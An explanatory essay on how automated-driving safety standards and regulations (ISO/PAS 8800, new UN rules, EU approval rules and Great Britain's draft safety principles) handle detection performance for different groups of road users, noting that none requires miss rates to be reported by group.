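ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI that behaves unsafely, whether or not anyone has attacked it. It describes properties a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI, the British standards body, works through an object detector as an example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025). The specification gives developers a place to record how a detector performs for different groups, if they decide this matters for safety. ISO's public summary mentions no minimum result for any group.

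In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation No. 185. Both follow the cybersecurity principles of Regulation 155 and require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from another security company, AUTOCRYPT.

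The new rules rely more on monitoring cars in use and on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A co-chair of the drafting group explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' page about the draft regulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft set no single performance figure. A manufacturer could include miss rates by group in its safety case, but none of these accounts mentions a duty to do so.

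The EU already had its own approval rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risks to its occupants and other road users. When the rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the compliance tests did not systematically include wheelchair users or people on e-scooters. Manufacturers were supposed to consider such people when choosing test scenarios, but ETSC thought this was not enough without an explicit requirement to test.

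Great Britain has come closest to a rule about groups of road users. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles and use them to decide which cars may drive themselves. The draft is in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation that, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, closed on 9 September 2026. The sixth of its ten principles includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that automated vehicles should interact safely with the road users most at risk, and it lists children, older adults and disabled people among them.

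The draft does not specify how large an increase would be disproportionate, nor does it require separate results for each group. The government also rejected an overall numerical target, arguing that small early deployments would produce too little data for statistically sound conclusions.

That is a good argument about crashes, because they are rare, and those involving one small group are rarer still. It is much weaker for detection, because a hundred labelled images can be enough to show a large rise in a detector's miss rate for one group before any crash happens.

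Some crash results are already reported by type of road user. The consultation cites Waymo's claim that its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer with cyclists. Neither figure separates children from adults.

The government left cyber resilience out of the principles and plans to cover it elsewhere in the regulations. An attack that made cars miss one group of pedestrians would concern both the officials who check for disproportionate risk and those who check for cyberattacks. Both could approve such a car unless one of them asks for miss rates by group.
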